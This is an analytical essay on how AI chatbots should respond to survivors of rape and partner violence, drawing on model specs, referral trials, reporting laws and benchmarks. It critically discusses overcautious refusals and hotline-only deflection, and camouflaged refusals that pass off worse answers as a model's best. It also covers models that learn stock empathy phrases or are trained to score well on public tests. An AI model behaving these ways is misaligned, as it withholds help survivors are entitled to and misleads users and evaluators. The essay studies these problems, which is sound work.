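Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith say they don't want Claude to help in a "refuse-if-in-doubt way". As an example of a bad rule, they give always recommending professional help when someone discusses emotional topics, even when it isn't in that person's interest. They worry that a model trained on this rule might learn to care more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. A model following the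 rule would give the hotline-only reply.

*Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* also quotes the constitution's passage on partial help. If Claude helps with only part of a task, it should either do that part as well as it can or make clear where it falls short, and must not pass off a deliberately worse answer as its best. This rules out the vague replies that participants in Zheng and colleagues' study preferred. Claude may keep its reasons for declining to itself, but it must be open about not helping.

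Leaving out the reason could be a mistake with a survivor, even where the rules allow it, because someone who already blames herself may come up with her own reason. Askell and Carlsmith also acknowledge that Claude doesn't always behave as the document intends. Li and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 called the request harmful, illegal or otherwise wrong in most of its refusals, which shows how judgmental its wording could be in practice.

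OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists rules from the February 2025 version that include supporting users in mental health discussions, protecting people's privacy and not facilitating illicit behaviour. Each of these three applies to a different part of the woman's message. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) tells the model to follow instructions except in categories that "require refusal or safe completion", which added the new training method to the written rules.

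According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update to the Spec added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". On 29 October 2026, the company reorganised the Spec around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to the announcement, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, this revision removes most of the detailed guidance on style.

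These values are compatible with open partial compliance. Honesty is a reason to say what the model has left out, and respect for human agency is a reason to let her decide whether to report. But the announcement doesn't explain how to word a refusal to someone who has disclosed violence. With less guidance on style, the wording may depend more on the model's training and judgment, so developers would need to test it rather than infer it from the rules.

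### Could acknowledging the disclosure do harm?

The most serious objection is that the user may be lying. An abuser could describe himself as a victim to get into his former partner's phone. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 people who send the message are abusers. Flat refusal and partial compliance both keep phone instructions from all 50, but only partial compliance helps the 950 survivors with the rest of their message.

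We can use the same numbers to decide whether to give instructions for breaking into the phone. If *q* is the share of abusers, *H* the harm one of them would do with the instructions, and *B* the benefit to one survivor, withholding the instructions is better when *qH* is greater than (1 − *q*)*B*. With 50 abusers in 1,000, the harm would have to be more than 19 times the benefit. The benefit is small if a survivor can preserve evidence lawfully, and it could be negative if breaking in puts her at risk, so stalking or violence against even a few people could easily outweigh it.

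Sympathy for an abuser does less damage, but it can still cause harm. Someone who controls a partner may already see himself as the injured one, and a chatbot that agrees could strengthen that belief. The model can limit this risk by responding to what the user describes without claiming to know that it happened. For example, it can say "what you describe is rape" instead of "he is a rapist", and a survivor can take either as a sign of belief.

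Helping with the written account is riskier than acknowledging the disclosure, because an abuser could use a polished false statement against the real victim. The trade-off therefore isn't limited to the phone. The model can reduce this risk by organising what the user reports, keeping their wording, marking gaps and adding nothing. This also protects real survivors, because an invented detail could undermine a true account.

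Under the policy that Yuan and colleagues describe, a model courteously refuses a user who expresses clear harmful intent, even when the user asks for general information that it would otherwise provide. If the woman wrote that she wanted the phone so she could find out where her ex sleeps and attack him, the model should stop discussing the phone. It could still acknowledge the rape in its refusal.

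Warmth can also mislead. Barmina and colleagues warn that supportive refusals may make a system seem to have emotional competence or a therapist's authority. Ni and Yang want developers to tell users that a chatbot's empathy is simulated and can be wrong. Even people's kind reactions had little measurable link to fewer symptoms, so an acknowledgement doesn't need to be effusive. It can take the disclosure seriously and correct a self-blaming belief without claiming that the chatbot is heartbroken.

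A stock phrase may fail even if the sentiment is right, as the validating reply did for some students in Catton and colleagues' experiment. Training can easily produce such replies, as it did in the fine-tuned PsychoSafe model. "I'm sorry you're going through this" would suit almost any message, whereas "freezing is not the same as agreeing" answers the doubt this woman expressed. A model can repeat someone's words mechanically, but mentioning a detail at least shows her which part of her message the reply is about.

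Finally, people disagree about how visible a refusal should be. Zheng and colleagues' participants preferred hidden refusals, but one experienced user in Tang and colleagues' study preferred even a flat refusal to a "camouflaged" one. For survivors, openness matters more than preference ratings because they may act on the answer. An open refusal can still come late in the reply. People often soften a refusal by explaining first, but Li and colleagues found that models did this in only about 3% of their refusals. Answering the safe parts first would give the woman a reason to keep reading, as long as the model then refuses in a plain sentence she can't miss.

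A reply along these lines might read:

> What you describe is serious, and freezing is not the same as agreeing. In many places, sex without consent is rape even if the person never said no, though the law varies. You don't have to decide what to call it today. I can help you write it down. You can start with whatever you remember, in any order, and I'll keep your wording and mark anything you're unsure about. I won't help you get into his phone, because that could put you at risk and make the messages harder to use. You can note what he wrote, who received it and how you know. His friend may still have the texts, and a lawyer or the police can explain how to get them lawfully.

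The reply says "I won't" because "I can't" would suggest a technical fault. The reason it gives concerns her interests rather than her character. It mentions a lawyer and the police only as ways to obtain the texts, and she can write the account without contacting either.

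## When does sending a survivor elsewhere help?

A hotline number can be practical help or a way of ending the conversation. Suppose a woman writes, "My boyfriend choked me on Sunday. He wants me back at the flat on Friday and I don't know what to do." A chatbot that replies with only a number distracts her from what she wrote. If it insists that she call the police, it also tries to take control. The same number becomes tangible aid if the chatbot responds to what she wrote, explains that an advocate could help her plan for Friday, and leaves the call up to her.

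The service also has to suit the survivor's needs. A suicide line is a poor match for someone who is afraid of her boyfriend but not suicidal. Many survivors want more than information. The National Institute of Justice's *Study Finds Agencies Can React More Supportively Than Family and Friends* (2018) reports that when DePrince's group asked women how services could treat survivors of sexual assault better, one common answer was information about obtaining resources, help obtaining them, or both.

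### Handing over a number or making an introduction

The cleanest test of only giving survivors contact details found no benefit. In *The impact of a referral card-based intervention on intimate partner violence*, Van Parys, Deschepper and colleagues (2017) recruited 249 women at 11 Belgian antenatal clinics who had disclosed violence or psychological abuse by a partner. Each woman was due to receive a sealed envelope after the birth, randomly assigned to contain either a small card listing services and safety tips or a thank-you card.

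About ten months later, the two groups did not differ significantly in violence, mental health, help-seeking or safety measures. The trial was large enough to detect a gap of about 20 percentage points in violence, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. The women rated the study's questionnaire and interview as more helpful than the referral card. Violence became less common across both groups, but every woman had answered questions about it, so the trial can't show whether answering them helped.

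*The Oklahoma Lethality Assessment Study* (Messing, Campbell and colleagues, 2015) evaluated a change in how police in seven Oklahoma jurisdictions referred victims of partner violence to a hotline. Officers had been giving victims a card with the toll-free number. After new training, they also asked 11 questions, out of the abuser's hearing, to identify women at high risk of being killed. The officer told a high-risk woman about the danger and asked whether she would speak to an advocate. If she agreed, the officer dialled the hotline and handed her the phone. The call lasted about ten minutes, and the officer had to respect a refusal, according to CrimeSolutions' *Lethality Assessment Program*, a US government summary.

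Officers screened 563 high-risk women in the study, and 347 (62%) of them took the call. By their first interview, usually about two weeks later, 30.5% of those who took the call had used a domestic violence service, compared with 21.9% of 342 high-risk women from before the change. Seven months on, violence had also fallen further among the women who took the call. After adjustment, the difference was 15 to 17 points on a scale that combines frequency and severity. In an example from Messing and colleagues, 17 points could represent two beatings, two other occasions of punching and one of slapping.

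Women who agree to talk to an advocate may be more ready to act than women who don't. When the researchers included everyone whom officers had classified as high-risk, the differences in service use and violence shrank but remained significant. About four in ten women dropped out before the second interview. The officers' warning may also have had an effect of its own. More of the women who took the call had a partner who was in jail or otherwise out of reach (46% versus 31%), which could explain part of the drop in violence.

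An emergency department tried a digital version. *Access to domestic violence advocacy by race, ethnicity and gender* (Brignone, Gomez and Munro-Kramer, 2022) covers 1,366 visits there. California law obliges medical staff to report injuries from domestic violence to the police. The new online form sent that report and, if the patient agreed, sent an advocacy agency a safe telephone number so that an advocate could call. Staff used the form in 740 of the visits. They chose when to use it, so the patients in those visits may have differed from the others in other ways.

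Ruiz Escobar, Pathak and Blanchard (2021), in *Screening and Referral Care Delivery Services and Unmet Health-Related Social Needs*, reviewed 35 American studies of referrals from health care, many of them for needs such as food and housing. In five of the studies, people did better with a direct or assisted referral than with information alone. The table includes two studies from this review, one by Coker and colleagues on partner violence and one by Silverstein and colleagues on helping families enrol a child in preschool.

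| Setting | Service people reached | Usual referral or care | Assisted introduction | Randomised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma police | Domestic violence service | 22% | 31% | No |
| Emergency department (women) | Advocacy agency | 16% | 33% | No |
| Primary care clinics (Coker) | Advocate at the clinic | 4% | 33% | No |
| Seattle clinics (Silverstein) | Preschool programme | 18% | 41% | Yes |

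(The paper's abstract gives 37% instead of 33% for the emergency department.) Coker's result partly reflects which services were available, since only one group's clinics provided on-site support and the two groups reported similar use of the other services. Ruiz Escobar and colleagues judged 34 of the 35 studies to be at high risk of bias.

An introduction probably gets more survivors to a service, but the evidence that it makes them safer comes mainly from Oklahoma. Even with an introduction, about two-thirds of the people in the three violence studies did not reach the service, so a chatbot that stops helping after a referral will leave most survivors without further help.

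A British trial went beyond the single introduction by training general practice staff and giving them a named advocate they could refer patients to. *Responding to Domestic Violence in General Practice* reports that the 24 practices with this programme recorded 22 times as many referrals as 24 without it. This figure doesn't measure what happened to the patients after referral.

A chatbot could copy parts of these introductions. It could tell the woman what an advocate will ask, help her write her first sentence, or open a chat with a live advocate in the same window. With her permission, it could also pass on a summary so that she doesn't have to start again. None of these studies tested a handover from a chatbot.

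### When the listener has to report

Some people can't leave the choice with a survivor, because the law requires them to report what she says. In most US states, health workers must report injuries from partner violence, and in 18 states and Puerto Rico every adult must report suspected child abuse, according to *The Impact of Mandatory Reporting Laws on Survivors of Intimate Partner Violence* (Lippy, Jumarali and colleagues, 2019). Most states also treat a child's exposure to domestic violence as harm to the child, so a mother who describes her own abuse may set off a report about her children.

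Lippy and colleagues analysed a 2015 survey of 2,462 adults who were waiting to chat with the US National Domestic Violence Hotline. About 35% had at least once avoided asking someone for help because they feared that person would have to report the abuse. Those who gave details had most often avoided a friend or relative. Many feared that their partner would be arrested and retaliate, or that they would lose their children.

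About 15% (341 people) had heard a warning that the listener would have to report what they said, and 61% of them changed what they shared. Some left out the violence, others stopped seeking help, and 2.5% decided to tell everything so that the listener would report it.

Around 8% said that someone had reported them. Of these, 51.2% thought the report had made their situation much worse, and 1.8% thought it had made things much better. Most of them (83.3%) said it had made things worse or changed nothing, so about one in six saw at least some improvement.

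The survey probably overstates the harm, because people made safe by a report had less reason to contact a hotline. Its questions also covered any report to an official, whether or not the law required it. Other studies have found more mixed opinions. Lippy and colleagues cite one in which few survivors opposed compulsory reporting outright, though nearly two in five would have been less likely to go to a shelter if they had known it would report them.

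American universities have adopted similar rules. In *Compelled Disclosure of College Sexual Assault*, Holland, Cortina and Freyd (2018) examined policies from 150 universities and found that the great majority required most or all employees to report a student's disclosure. Supporters argue that more reports let a university investigate more assaults and help more survivors. Holland and colleagues found little evidence for these benefits and some signs of harm. Holland (2025) cites evidence that student survivors and the professionals who support them prefer reports made only with the survivor's consent.

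The case for mandatory reporting is much stronger for children. A seven-year-old can't move out, may depend on the abuser for food, and may not know the abuse is wrong. An adult who keeps her secret could leave her and her siblings with the person hurting them. Reporting laws exist partly to protect people who can't protect themselves, as Lippy and colleagues acknowledge, and to reach violence that happens in private.

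These laws can also deter children from seeking help. In the same Hotline survey, 48% of survivors under 18 had not asked someone for help because of the laws, according to the Youth Today opinion article *Domestic violence survivors say mandatory reporting laws made their lives worse* (2017). But children who contact a hotline by themselves are probably teenagers, so the figure is weak evidence about younger children. It also leaves out children who were rescued by a report and never needed the hotline.

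This evidence favours asking adults who can decide for themselves before telling anyone else, but waiting for a young child's consent could be a serious mistake. Either way, a service should explain the limits of its confidentiality before someone confides in it, even though some people will then say less. One survivor in Lippy and colleagues' survey wrote, "I didn't trust anyone again in this type of position," after learning that a victims' advocate had to inform the prosecutor about a conversation the survivor had believed was confidential.

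### What chatbot laws require

Reporting laws of this kind place duties on people and cover abuse, while the new state chatbot laws place duties on companies, and their emergency rules mostly cover suicide and self-harm.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) took effect in January 2026. It covers "companion chatbots", which it defines as systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship. The lawyers Eichen and Leong (2026) say in *Adam's Law* that this probably includes some general-purpose chatbots. A company must have a protocol to stop its chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the protocol must refer them to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. The law imposes no equivalent duty when a user discloses rape or partner violence.

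California added stronger protections for children in September 2026 with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. From July 2027, companies that let children use companion chatbots must assess the risks before a release and refer children in crisis to help. If a company concludes that a child is in real and immediate danger of suicide or self-harm, it must either alert a linked parent or offer the child a direct route to a crisis line such as 988. Eichen and Leong describe no separate duty to respond when a child discloses abuse.

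Other states have made similar choices. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that all 12 laws require companies to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to help. Several also cover severe emotional crises, violence towards others or eating disorders. A survivor in acute distress might count as being in a severe emotional crisis, but the paper doesn't list abuse of the user among the additions.

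A company could therefore comply with SB 243's referral rule while responding badly to every survivor who isn't suicidal. It could also apply its suicide protocol to survivors because it has no better one, and send a woman who is afraid of her boyfriend to a suicide line.

From July 2027, SB 243 also requires companies to report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. Suppose companies A and B each have 1,000 suicidal users. Company A gives 900 of them one well-chosen referral each. Company B shows a banner whenever anyone types the word "die", and the banner appears 10,000 times but reaches only 700 of its suicidal users. Company B would report about 11 times as many referrals as company A, even though it missed 300 suicidal users and company A missed 100.

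According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have counted how often a company detected suicidal thoughts. Publishing both numbers would be more informative, though a company with a poor detector would still miss people and leave them out of its count.

SB 243 sets no target for the number of referrals, so having to report that number gives companies only a weak reason to issue generic ones. The threat of lawsuits is probably a stronger reason. Someone injured by a violation can claim at least $1,000 per violation, so a missed referral can be expensive, while SB 243 sets no penalty for an unnecessary banner. Companies must also report their protocols to "prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation". A cautious company could take that as a reason to avoid the subject, which would encourage the withdrawal that Judd and colleagues criticised.

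SB 243 does not require the referral to replace the conversation. Oregon's law, which takes effect in 2027, goes further. Tobey and colleagues report that if a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources, the company must offer "additional intervention" based on clinical best practice, so repeating the same hotline number would presumably not be enough.

### Who might read the alert?

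Alerting a parent could save the life of a suicidal teenager, since a parent can lock away medicines and stay with her. But if her stepfather is abusing her, he could learn from the same alert that she has talked. Eichen and Leong mention no exception for abusive parents in their summary of Adam's Law. The law lets a company offer a direct route to 988 instead, which is safer when a child has described someone at home as a danger.

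An adult could choose a trusted contact in advance, which leaves more of the decision with her. But she may name a partner whom she later comes to fear. The chatbot should therefore check with her before contacting anyone, unless waiting would put her life at risk. Any alert should reveal as little as possible of what she wrote.

Many survivors don't want the police involved either. In another Hotline survey, more than half of the 637 women, all of whom had experienced partner violence, said that calling the police would make things worse, according to the *National Survey* from WSCADV, Washington State's coalition against domestic violence. This is a reason not to send officers automatically after every disclosure, but it is a weaker reason to do nothing during an attack, when a woman may be unable to make the call herself.

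Even without an alert, an abuser may be able to read her phone. Brignone and colleagues note that survivors feel they have to hide a printed hotline number from an abuser. A chat history can expose much more, including her plans and her own account of the violence. WSCADV's page for *There's No One I Can Trust* opens by warning that someone may be tracking the reader's internet activity and gives a telephone number to call instead. A chatbot could give a similar warning before it discusses where she might go on Friday. Deleting the conversation isn't always better, because a suddenly empty history may make him suspicious and she may want the record as evidence.

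The Oklahoma officers could see who was in the room, but a chatbot has to ask, and the abuser may answer. If the chatbot remembers earlier conversations, he could open it and ask what the survivor has been saying. A notification could also appear on her screen while he is beside her. Adam's Law requires companies to switch off persistent memory and push notifications by default for children. The same settings would make sense for an adult who has disclosed violence at home.

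A law that New York's governor signed in October 2026 could complicate this kind of advice. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that the law bars companion chatbots from encouraging secrecy in children. The ban makes sense for a chatbot that tells a child to hide their conversations from caring parents, but a 15-year-old whose father hurts her may need to be told to use a device he can't read. A policy analyst quoted in the article says that several of the law's categories are broad or undefined, so it is unclear how the ban would apply in her case.

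### Chatbots built for survivors

A general chatbot could also refer a survivor to a specialist one. The National Domestic Violence Hotline offers Ruth, an AI chatbot from the Parasol Cooperative, a non-profit of survivors, advocates and technologists. The Hotline presents Ruth as an option for people who can't reach a live advocate, and its page *Get Involved with The Hotline* lists telephone, chat and text services for those who want to talk to a person.

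Some survivors would rather not talk to a person. The makers of Aimee Says, another specialist chatbot, told Nonprofit Quarterly that one user preferred it to advocates. A specialist chatbot may be the only referral such a survivor would accept, although one comment relayed by the product's makers can't show how common this preference is.

Specialist chatbots are not yet a substitute for an advocate. Kasper's undergraduate thesis, *The Use of AI Chatbots in Domestic Violence and Sexual Assault Contexts* (2026), compared replies from ChatGPT, Gemini and four specialist systems, including Ruth and Aimee Says, with the guidance expected of a trained advocate. The chatbots fell short of that standard, and some replies were incomplete or inappropriate. A social worker Kasper interviewed said survivors mostly use chatbots alongside counsellors and lawyers. Unresolved problems with confidentiality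 also came up in the interview, and a survivor should know about them before a chatbot sends her to another chatbot.

A referral from one chatbot to another can easily become one more redirection for a survivor. If the first chatbot could have answered her question safely, sending her on gains her little and makes her tell her story twice. The referral is more useful when the second service can do something the first can't, such as connect her to a nearby advocate.

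### When the referral should come first

If a woman writes that her husband is breaking down the door, the chatbot should immediately tell her to call the emergency number or get to safety if she can. The same applies to someone who has just taken an overdose or is bleeding heavily. These people need physical help that a chatbot can't give, and asking how they feel would delay it. If the woman can't speak because her husband might hear, the chatbot should help her find a silent way to reach help.

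A deadline can also justify giving the referral first, even when the danger is less visible. Medicine to prevent HIV has to start within 72 hours of exposure, and emergency contraception works only up to about five days after sex. A survivor who writes the morning after a rape could lose these options while a chatbot helps her describe what happened. The chatbot should give the deadline along with the referral, because "a clinic can give you medicine to prevent HIV, but only within 72 hours" lets her decide whether to go, while "you need to go to hospital" doesn't. It shouldn't promise that the visit will stay private, since staff may have to report her injuries.

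The woman whose boyfriend choked her on Sunday also needs medical advice before the chatbot answers her question about Friday. Strangulation can injure blood vessels in the neck, and symptoms may appear days later. The chatbot should start by telling her this, urge her to be examined today, and tell her to call an ambulance if she has trouble breathing, speaking or seeing. If she replies that a doctor has already checked her neck, it can go straight to her question.

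## How should refusals be tested against survivors' outcomes?

Developers usually test refusals by sending a model single messages and counting how often it declines or complies. This can show whether the model gives out dangerous instructions, but not how a survivor feels after reading the reply or whether she tells anyone else. To learn that, researchers would have to follow people for weeks after the chatbot replies, and nobody appears to have done this for refusals.

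### What a refusal benchmark measures

A refusal benchmark is a fixed set of test messages, each labeled as one the model should answer or decline, and the score is the share the model handles correctly. Tang and colleagues point out that these benchmarks usually test single messages and seldom state the policy behind each label, so they rest on a vague idea of harm.

Röttger and colleagues published XSTest, the over-refusal test later used on PsychoSafe, in 2024. Its harmless questions include how to kill a computer process. Over-refusal remains a problem for survivors, but a model can pass this kind of test and still treat them badly.

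A benchmark that checks only whether a model complies or declines correctly can miss how it responds to a disclosure. In one hypothetical item, a woman writes that a man raped her last night and asks what a forensic examination involves. The model accurately lists the procedures but never acknowledges the rape. In a second item, a woman describes years of beatings and asks how to poison her husband. The model replies, "This request is wrong and I won't be part of it," which could come across as blame. The benchmark would still score the model 100%, because it was right to answer the first request and decline the second.

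Disclosures without a request would not fit into such a benchmark at all, because neither "comply" nor "refuse" is the right answer.

### What happens after the first reply

Some differences appear only in longer conversations. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. In each, a simulated user began by disclosing suicidal thoughts. Whenever the chatbot recommended outside help, the user declined, up to ten times, with lines such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you". The user then changed the subject to medieval history.

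The chatbots recommended outside help in their first reply in 99.7% of the conversations, so a test that ended there would have given all 17 almost the same score. But after the user said no, eight of them immediately dropped the recommendation in at least half of their conversations. Claude Opus 5.5 kept recommending help through an average of 0.01 rejections, compared with 9.94 for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

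Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating the referral, but after the change of subject it asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of its replies. The four Claude models asked about safety in nearly every reply while the user was declining help, but they rarely recommended any help. It isn't obvious which approach is better. Only 2% of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek help asked what might be getting in the way.

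Nepal and colleagues also found that the chatbots that gave up soonest were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. In all five product lines where the researchers could compare two versions, the newer version gave up sooner, so a developer can't assume that an earlier version's result still holds. But the simulated user had no personal history and declined in the same words every time, and the researchers tested the models without the extra instructions and filters that consumer apps may add.

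A test of how AI systems respond to survivors of violence would need a different scoring rule. If a woman is not in immediate danger, repeating the same referral ten times would resemble the controlling reactions that survivors describe. The test could instead give the system credit for asking what worries her about the service and accepting her answer.

Some faults appear only over several sessions. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) tested an AI assistant's support over repeated conversations and scored both what it included and what it left out. After a crisis or a later reference to one, about 69% of sessions contained at least one behaviour that clinicians recommend, such as involving a loved one. But in the standard version of the test, the omission rate was 0.59 for suicidal thoughts and 0.61 for self-harm. A scoring rule that only checked for one recommended behaviour would have missed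 these omissions.

### From the reply to what the survivor does next

The table sets out five measures, from the easiest to collect to the hardest.

| Measure | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Coding replies by reaction type | How often a model blames, distracts, takes control or gives practical help | Whether these replies hurt or help anyone |
| Ratings by survivors and clinicians | Whether informed readers find a reply hurtful, safe or useful | How it feels to someone who has just disclosed |
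| Perceived invalidation and shame straight after the exchange | Whether one reply makes people feel worse than another, if chance decides who gets which | Whether the feeling lasts |
| Willingness to disclose again | Whether a reply changes whom people intend to tell | Whether they tell anyone |
| Help sought weeks later | Whether a reply changes what people do | Whether the help was any good |

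Researchers could code the replies by adapting the SRQ's categories and adding the refusal features that Li and colleagues defined. Agreement between Li and colleagues' AI coder and human coders was good on whether a refusal presented the request as wrong (kappa 0.79). It was weaker on whether the reply provided a useful alternative (0.61), the feature that matters most for partial compliance, so people should check a sample of those codes by hand.

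Survivors and clinicians should both rate replies, since the professionals in Tang and colleagues' survey saw refusals somewhat more favourably than users did. Survivors can rate written exchanges between other people and a chatbot, so they don't have to disclose anything themselves.

Researchers need the later measures because a reply can improve one outcome and worsen another. *A brief therapeutic conversation with AI* reports two experiments in which 1,175 people discussed a personal problem with GPT-4 Turbo, which acted either as a therapist or as a neutral interviewer. People who talked to the "therapist" felt better about their problem but became less willing to see a human therapist, an effect that a study measuring only feelings would have missed.

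The students in Dworkin's study were more likely to tell someone else after being blamed or disbelieved, so a rise in re-disclosure doesn't prove that a reply was good. Researchers should ask people whether they told someone else and why.

Researchers testing refusals should also ask survivors whom they would tell. In *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts*, Heo, McBride and colleagues (2026) added chatbots and anonymous online sources to the General Help Seeking Questionnaire, which covers people's intentions to turn to friends, relatives, therapists and other sources. They gave the adapted version to 58 people with depression or anxiety. The same adaptation could show whether a survivor has given up on chatbots, on people or on both.

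Separate answers matter because talking to a chatbot can change whom people want to talk to next. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, randomly assigned people to discuss an emotional experience for five minutes with an AI or a stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who talked to a stranger.

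In a separate 28-day study, they asked people to talk to ChatGPT every day. The share who would choose a human for personal issues fell from 82.6% to 72.3% among those who discussed personal topics, and hardly changed among those who discussed impersonal ones. If a supportive reply made survivors more willing to disclose again, but only to a chatbot, a single question about overall willingness to disclose would not show this.

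### Which measures do current tests cover?

Existing mental-health tests mostly cover the first two measures, and survivors take no part in the ratings. One of the best documented is VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health), from the mental health company Spring Health. It tests chatbots in conversations with simulated users at different levels of suicide risk. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) describes its five areas: detecting possible risk, asking about it, guiding the user to human care, talking supportively and respecting the limits of AI.

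A reply that blames, shames, minimises or invalidates in a potentially harmful way gets the worst rating for supportive conversation. Several of the SRQ's negative reactions would therefore lower a chatbot's score, but only when the simulated user shows signs of suicide risk.

*K-Bench*, a newer test by Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2026), includes domestic violence. Its 200 simulated cases, of up to 20 turns each, also cover suicide, self-harm, substance misuse and conversations with no risk. The researchers tested 33 models in 125 configurations. Average scores for the four kinds of risk ranged from 88.9 out of 100 for domestic violence to 92.3 for self-harm. Sexual assault has no category of its own, so a model could do well on K-Bench without ever responding to someone who had been raped by a stranger or a friend.

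Both tests depend on simulated users. Clinicians gave VERA-MH's simulated users mixed ratings for realism. Vowels and colleagues compared theirs with 50 real conversations and found considerable overlap, but those conversations came from studies that had screened out people at risk. The comparison therefore can't show whether a simulated survivor of domestic violence writes like a real one.

The therapists' codes for OLMo and the 29-question rubric that Goel and colleagues used also describe only the replies. Catton and colleagues measured shame and perceived invalidation in an experiment, but their participants were students who had described an ordinary embarrassing event. A researcher could combine these tools but would still have to recruit survivors and follow them over time.

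### Do AI judges agree with clinicians and survivors?

Most of these tests use an AI judge, because clinicians can't read every reply from every new model. Early results were poor. According to the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), the judge gave the best rating 88% of the time, compared with 46% for clinicians. It never gave the worst rating, "Actively Damaging", which clinicians gave 7% of the time. But the clinicians' ratings matched one another only 36% to 48% of the time, depending on the question, so the scoring instructions were probably part of the problem.

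The developers then narrowed the questions and arranged them in steps. Bentley and colleagues had three clinicians rate each of 90 conversations with a revised rubric. The clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77 on a chance-corrected scale like kappa, and the AI judge's agreement with their consensus was 0.81. *VERA-MH* (2026) also reports agreement of 0.78 between different AI judges, but this is less reassuring because models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

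K-Bench's judge matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of items, while pairs of clinicians matched each other on 89.4%. The two figures measure different things, so the gap doesn't show that the judge was more reliable than a clinician. Suppose each item has two possible answers and every clinician independently gives the right one 94.4% of the time. Two clinicians would then agree on about 89.4% of items (0.944² + 0.056²), although each would match a perfect consensus on 94.4%. On these assumptions, the judge did about as well as a typical clinician.

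Raw agreement percentages can also make a judge look more reliable than it is. If 95% of replies deserve a pass on some item, a judge that passes everything will be right 95% of the time and will miss every failure. K-Bench's judge agreed with clinicians on all the items about clinical judgement, where nearly every model did well. Its agreement on how well models explored each risk was lowest for domestic violence, at 81.8%, compared with 89.1% for suicide. Pairs of clinicians also agreed least about domestic violence on these items, at 80.4%.

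None of these studies compared an AI judge's ratings with survivors' ratings. The experiments by Shi and colleagues suggest that they could differ. Some participants had wanted to talk to an AI, and others had wanted a person but got an AI. An AI judge rated the replies to both groups as equally empathetic, but the people who had wanted a person felt less empathy from them. The judge was given only the text, without the expectations that participants brought to it. AI judges are useful for screening thousands of replies, but survivors need to rate a sample.

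### When sounding empathetic becomes the target

If developers reward a model for sounding empathetic, it can learn to produce sympathetic phrases without getting better at helping. In Li and colleagues' study, for instance, the category for empathy includes stock expressions of concern as well as replies to something specific. "I'm so sorry, that sounds incredibly painful" would count, even if the next sentence was a refusal to discuss the assault.

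Scores for supportive tone are also no longer useful for distinguishing between good models. In K-Bench, the leading models from different providers all scored close to the maximum for supportive conversation. Scores for exploring risk varied far more, from 22.1 to 93.1 across all configurations. To score well on exploring risk, a model has to find out about the person's situation, for example whether the violence is getting worse.

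More empathy from a chatbot might even reduce the chance that a survivor talks to a person. In the 28-day study, people whose chatbot expressed more empathy were less likely to choose a human afterwards, with odds 0.55 times as high for each extra standard deviation of empathy, after adjustment for their preference at the start. This is only a correlation, and people with more troubles to share may draw more empathy and also come to prefer the chatbot for other reasons. Still, it is a reason to check where people go next before rewarding chatbots for warmth.

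Vowels and colleagues keep K-Bench's prompts and scoring examples private so that developers can't train a model on them, but this also means outsiders can't check the test items for mistakes. VERA-MH's code is public, so outsiders can check it, but developers could also train a model to score well on it. A test for survivors could publish its scoring rules with a few examples and use new, private cases for each round.

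PsychoSafe's evaluation averaged its scores, so a hotline-only reply could earn half the points. VERA-MH instead rates each area by its most serious fault, so a kind opening can't make up for blaming the user later. A test for survivors could rate the whole reply by its most serious fault.

### What trials have measured so far

The closest existing trial concerns eating disorders. In *Effects of Chatbot Components to Facilitate Mental Health Services Use* (November 2024), Fitzsimmons-Craft, Rackoff and colleagues studied 205 people who had screened positive for an eating disorder and were not in treatment. They randomized which of four components each person's chatbot included: information about eating disorders, motivational interviewing, personalized service recommendations, and repeated check-ins with reminders. They followed up with participants after 2, 6 and 14 weeks.

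In the trial, only the repeated check-ins made people more likely to report using mental health services. If survivors respond similarly, the wording of a single reply may matter less than whether anyone asks again later. Ratings are also a poor substitute for outcomes. People who received motivational interviewing rated the chatbot as more helpful, but their readiness to change declined more.

No trial from 2025 or 2026 seems to have recorded whether people sought help after talking to a chatbot, let alone after a refusal. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or assessment alone, and measured depression, anxiety and well-being. *Safety and User Experience*, a trial of the Woebot app with 160 people, ended after two weeks with no follow-up.

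Other studies measured only intentions. In *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025), a trial with 915 American adults, AI messages raised people's intention to take a stool test by about 13 points out of 100, compared with 7.5 for material written by experts. The effect on completed tests is unknown and could be much smaller. Nepal and colleagues cite evidence that programmes to encourage help-seeking have improved attitudes but, on average, not behaviour.

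In *Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked 768 students to imagine using a chatbot. A warning that it couldn't replace professional care made students more aware of its limits, and those who were more aware had stronger intentions to seek professional help. This is mildly encouraging for refusals that explain the model's limits. But the researchers randomised only the warning, so the link between awareness and intention is a correlation.

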